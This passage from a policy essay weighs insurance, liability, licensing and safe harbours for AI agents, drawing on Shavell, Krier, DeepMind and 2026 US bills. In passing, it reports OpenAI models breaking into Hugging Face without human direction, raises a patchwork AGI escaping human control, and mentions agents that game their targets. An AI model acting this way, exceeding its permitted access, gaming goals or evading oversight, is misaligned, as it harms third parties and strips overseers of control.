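Tomašev and colleagues recommend insurance partly because responsibility is so hard to establish in a group. But ordinary liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, so responsibility still has to be established. A common fund that paid on proof of harm alone would remove that requirement, and the insurance pool that receives forfeited deposits might develop into one.

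Insurers have little to base a price on for either kind of insurance. Xu and colleagues say that there are no histories of completed claims for AI agents yet. They suggest setting the premium from a record of what the agent did on each job and what the customer stood to lose. In a simulated group of customers, charging everyone the same price for the same product gave premiums that differed from the expected loss by about $17,700 per job on average, compared with $569 for their method. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, and some financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000.

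The losses in this test came from rules the researchers wrote, though human experts accepted 295 of the 300 they checked. The result is good evidence that one price per product would be unfair, but weaker evidence that the new premiums would match real claims.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that insurers can't cover a general-purpose agent as such, only a defined role with limited permissions and a history of similar jobs. This supports an idea from the DeepMind paper, that agents should register for roles such as "data analyst" and premiums should depend on the role. C, which only reads filings, might qualify. But A could assemble a different team for every report, and a team that has never worked together has no history for an insurer to check.

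Trout and colleagues are more optimistic. They think cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars per company by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Their lead author works for a company in the AI insurance business, so he has an interest in this being true. But they acknowledge that more than 90% of insurers' current exposure to AI agents is in older policies that weren't priced with agents in mind, and that many insurers are responding by excluding AI.

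They also don't think waiting for more claims will solve the problem, because agents are improving so fast that old claims soon stop being a good guide. They would rather test the agents directly and keep monitoring them. Their most encouraging precedent is nuclear power. Insurers had very few accidents to study, but estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A later study found this to be roughly right, whereas a government report from the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. The comparison is limited, though, because an agent can change within months, while reactor designs change over decades.

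Shared models are a more serious obstacle. Insurance works because policyholders' bad years seldom coincide. Xu and colleagues show mathematically that if one fault can hit everyone at once, adding more policyholders doesn't remove the risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that claims average £1,000 per policy in a normal year, but £100,000 in the one year in a hundred when a shared model fails. The break-even premium is £1,990. An insurer with 10,000 policies would collect £19.9 million a year and owe £1 billion in the bad year.

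Insurers can protect themselves by excluding failures of the shared model, but that exclusion could leave the start-up's insurer paying nothing. Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover for losses above about $50 billion. They suggest that AI developers insure one another and that the government cover the largest losses. A patchwork AGI that escaped human control could easily cause more than $50 billion in damage, so private insurance would be far more useful for misread filings than for the danger that prompted the DeepMind paper.

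## Liability after harm compared with permission in advance

If neither a developer nor its insurer could pay for an accident, a right to damages is worth little, and the law may do better to prevent the accident. Licensing tries to do this by forbidding an activity until an authority permits it. A safe harbour, which is less restrictive, protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a stated standard. Krier doesn't discuss licensing or safe harbours in his essay or in his interview with Justified Posteriors, so his apparent preference for accountability after harm is an inference from his other remarks.

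The interview somewhat supports the inference. One of the hosts complains about a colleague who doesn't wash, and asks whether the colleague has a right to smell or the host has a right not to smell him. Krier sides with the colleague. He calls his bias classical liberal and appeals to the harm principle, which lets people do as they like until they harm someone else. A licence, by contrast, requires an official's approval before anyone may act.

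Even when Krier keeps a rule, he lets people bargain over it. He would keep an 11 p.m. limit on noisy parties, but only to determine who pays whom. Neighbours who wanted quiet before 11 would pay the host, and a host who wanted to make noise after 11 would pay the neighbours.

### The case for waiting

Krier's essay supports a case for waiting that has four premises: regulators lack the local knowledge to write good rules, interest groups capture the rules they do write, general law already covers most harms, and bargaining and competition correct many of the rest. If all four are true, a rule made in advance will usually do more harm than good.

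The point about knowledge works best for things like noise, where a good rule depends on what thousands of different households want. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is equally dangerous everywhere. Governments also hold classified research on biological and nuclear weapons that developers can't see, so some of the relevant knowledge is already centralized. And judges may know no more than regulators. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues that judges and state governments lack the expertise to enforce AI liability consistently, though LawAI replies that he understates both the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability. But a judge hears the case after the accident, and finding out why an agent dropped a pair of brackets is far easier than listing in advance everything an agent might drop.

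Licensing carries a risk of regulatory capture. Large developers can afford tests that would ruin a start-up, so they may lobby for them. But companies can also weaken liability by lobbying legislatures to limit what victims may claim. Krier expects AI to audit public spending, watch for regulatory capture in real time and show governments how their policies work in practice. If that happens, regulators will be better informed and harder to capture, which will weaken two of his reasons for distrusting them.

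Applying general law to AI harms requires no new statute, and The Cognitive Revolution points out that a company's liability grows with the risks it takes. The Guardian's *AI and Liability* (2026) concedes that companies may be unable to run AI lawyers and doctors at a profit if they are liable for what these systems say, and treats that result as acceptable. Liability after harm can therefore keep a product off the market as surely as a licensing requirement can. But it gives victims little practical help if they can't trace the harm or if whoever caused it can't pay. According to *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023), digital liability has traditionally arisen after the event, but the consensus behind that approach is dissolving.

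Krier says that no company or person wants an agent that games its targets instead of doing the job, and he's surely right. Competition punishes agents that annoy their users, but it also rewards speed. Suppose two developers each have a model that needs three more months of safety tests. Whichever waits may lose its customers to the other, so both release early even though both would rather wait. They could agree to wait, but competition law discourages deals between rivals, and a third developer could ignore the deal anyway. A rule that binds everyone would solve the problem.

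### What Krier would forbid

Krier doesn't extend this argument to catastrophic risks. He writes that someone who wants to release a pathogen isn't a market participant, and that the system of agents he proposes "can do little to stop them". He uses the phrase "recipe for ruin" for a discovery that would let one person threaten civilisation, such as an easy way to make nuclear weapons. Nobody can put a price on that risk or bargain over it. Preventing it is the state's job, and Krier wants the state to set "absolute boundaries" on what agents may do, including a ban on actions that create risks like man-made pandemics.

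Banning an act is different from requiring permission for things that could be used to commit it. Murder is illegal, but nobody needs a permit to buy a kitchen knife. How far Krier's exception reaches depends on which actions count as creating the risk. If only releasing the pathogen counts, criminal law already forbids it, though the threat of prison may not deter someone who is willing to die. If publishing a model that gives anyone the recipe also counts, someone has to test the model before it is published, and an authority has to be able to block publication.

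The wider reading fits his words better, since he wants to limit what agents may do "in the first place". But he doesn't explain how the state would enforce the limit. He also resists treating AI itself as a weapon of mass destruction, a view he calls "quite myopic" because it makes a central authority look like the obvious answer.

The exception is also mainly about malicious people. Krier says in the interview that he worries more about misuse than about models with bad goals of their own. But no malicious user directed the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, so a rule aimed at bioterrorists would not have stopped them.

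### The paper Krier signed

Tomašev and colleagues, including Krier, much more strongly favour setting conditions in advance. Agents would need certification, a verified identity and insurance to enter their proposed market. They contrast this with oversight after the event. They also propose four layers of defence: the design of the market, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would keep agents away from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. They say a human should check an agent's code, payments and messages before these affect the outside world.

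Krier's delivery truck example couldn't work if a human had to approve every clean air fee, because the approvals would bring back the transaction costs that the agents had removed.

The two positions might be reconciled in two ways, but both have problems. First, the paper is mainly about a patchwork AGI, which could be dangerous enough to fall within the essay's exception for catastrophe. However, its safeguards are also meant to prevent harm from less capable groups of agents. Second, a private company might run the market, making the entry conditions terms of service that an owner could refuse. This would fit Krier's nested layers well, but an owner who refused could take the agent to a market with no conditions, and the safeguards would then protect nobody from it. To work, the conditions would probably need the force of law, which would turn them into a licence.

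### Shavell's conditions

In his 1984 article "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety", the economist Steven Shavell set out four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when companies understand their own risks better than officials do. It also costs less to run, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check even careful companies. Regulation works better when injurers can't pay or victims are unlikely to sue. Shavell concluded that it is often best to combine the two. In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel considers the same choice for generative AI, between public regulation, tort liability and a mixture of both.

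A company whose customer-service bot gives wrong answers about refunds can read the bot's transcripts, so it knows the problem better than any official, and it can afford to repay its customers. But if the errors cost a million people £3 each, few of them will bother to sue. If agents made legal work as cheap as Krier expects, people could pursue these small claims, and liability would work for harms that it now misses.

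Cheap legal work helps much less when the harm is an attack with a pathogen. The developer knows how its model performed in tests, the government knows more about weapons, and neither has a good estimate of the chance of an attack. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. The attacker may hide, and if he ran a downloaded model on his own computer, investigators may never learn which model he used. Regulation also costs less here than it first appears, because only a few developers make the most capable models. Checking those few models is manageable, unlike checking the agent in every travel app.

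Given these conditions, permission in advance makes sense for the most capable models and liability for nearly everything else. Krier could accept that and still keep most of his essay's argument.

### A loss too large to pay for

Liability can deter too little when a developer can't pay for all the harm it might cause. As an invented example, suppose a new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $50 billion loss, and a $20 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $50 million, so the precaution is well worth buying. But a developer with $5 billion can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay only $5 million. If it cares only about money, it won't spend $20 million on the precaution.

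Choosing between negligence and strict liability makes no difference, because under either rule the developer loses everything if the disaster happens, an average loss of $5 million. Liability alone would persuade only a developer with at least $20 billion to lose, so it works better on a company like Google than on a start-up with an equally dangerous model.

Weil's remedy is punitive damages, which make a defendant pay more than the victim lost. A court would add them when a smaller accident showed that the developer had risked a disaster it could not pay for. Suppose the same flaw has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $10 million accident. The developer's assets leave $45 billion of the possible disaster uncovered, an expected loss of $45 million. To make the developer bear that expected loss, the court would have to add $4.5 billion in punitive damages to the $10 million claim.

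| Liability for a developer with $5 billion | Expected payment without the precaution | Buys the $20 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| **For the disaster alone** | $5 million | No |
| **For both accidents, with $4.5 billion of punitive damages** | About $50 million | Yes |
| **For both accidents, with punitive damages of nine times the smaller loss** | About $6 million | No |

The last row matters because the US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. Punitive damages also work here only if a smaller accident happens first and a judge can estimate the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened.

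A regulator could order the precaution without knowing the exact risk, because the $20 million is worth spending whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 2,500. But if the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the order makes the developer spend $20 million to avoid $5 million of expected harm. Mistakes of this size are easy to make. The two estimates of nuclear risk described earlier differed by a factor of fifty, and the government's was worse.

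The law could instead require the developer to insure against the whole $50 billion. An insurer would charge at least $50 million without the precaution, so the developer would pay for the precaution. But private insurers are unlikely to offer that much cover, and compulsory insurance is itself a condition the developer must meet in advance.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is meant to encourage developers to meet a safety standard without requiring them to. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private expert bodies to certify AI models. The original version would have given developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage if their model was certified when the harm occurred. The legislature didn't pass the bill in 2025. Instead, it passed SB 53, which requires large developers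 to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Safe harbours are attractive because they offer certainty. A small developer can't easily predict what a jury will consider reasonable in three years, but it can follow a published list of tests. A private body can also update the list faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2022) recommends a comprehensive set of safe harbours for AI, to encourage innovation and make the law more predictable.

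But a certified developer has less reason to look for dangers that the certification doesn't cover. If several certifiers compete for developers' fees, the most lenient may attract the most business. And people harmed by a certified model may get nothing. American law also limits lawsuits against vaccine makers, but a fund financed by a tax on vaccines compensates people who are injured. A safe harbour with a similar fund would be much easier to defend.

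Safe harbours are particularly weak against catastrophe. If the certificate requires the $20 million precaution, the developer with $5 billion won't apply for it just to be protected from liability for the disaster, because that protection is worth only $5 million to it. If the certificate also protects the developer from ordinary claims that would have cost it $25 million, the total protection is worth $30 million and the developer will apply. The precaution then prevents the disaster, but victims of ordinary accidents lose $25 million in compensation.

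### American practice and the bills of 2026

The US government has moved towards permission in advance without passing a licensing law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework in which developers show the government their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

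This is a bad form of licensing even for people who want a licence. A developer can't prepare for a test without knowing what it involves. Yet in early November 2026, five months after the order, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Krier's essay gives a more general reason for concern, which the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem. People in power can't credibly promise not to exploit that power later, because nobody outside the state can enforce a contract against the state. An official who can block a model for a good reason might later block one because its developer criticised the government. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce that danger but not remove it.

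Congress is considering more formal systems, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Such approval is a licence in the ordinary sense, so the regulator in the $50 billion example could refuse it until the developer bought the precaution, however little money the developer had.

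The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Shavell recommended a similar combination. The liability rule would presumably have let Hugging Face bring a claim against OpenAI without having to show that OpenAI had been careless. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which goes far beyond anything in Krier's essay. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI development.

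### Google's proposal

Krier says in the interview that his public writing is almost entirely separate from his day-to-day work, so Google's own plan isn't evidence of what he thinks.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis, who runs the laboratory where Krier works, wants a body that can screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grow. The industry would fund it and technical experts would staff it, but it would answer to the US government. The proposal suggests that Hassabis does not expect competition alone to keep AI safe.

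In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), a podcast interview, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, compares the proposed Frontier AI Regulatory Organization to FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. He says the new organization could pay market salaries to computer scientists and revise its standards every few months. It would decide which models to cover based on their capabilities, because small models are becoming too capable for a computing-power threshold to work. Government laboratories would still run classified tests for the most extreme risks. Existing law, with some updates, would deal with less capable AI already in wide use.

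This division resembles the one that Shavell's conditions suggest, and Krier's exception for catastrophe allows it. But an industry-funded regulator is an obvious target for capture by industry, which Krier worries about. Frazier asks Walker whether the plan might protect large companies from competition, and whether the new body might turn into a slow government agency, as FINRA has come under tighter federal control. Walker answers that its designers should learn from similar bodies, including from how they chose their boards. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't explain how a body that depends on Google's money would refuse Google permission.

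Walker also doesn't say whether a developer could release a model that failed the tests, or whether passing them would protect the developer in court. Google is proposing a licence if failure blocks a release, and a safe harbour if passing limits liability. Under a safe harbour, people injured by an approved model may have nobody to sue.
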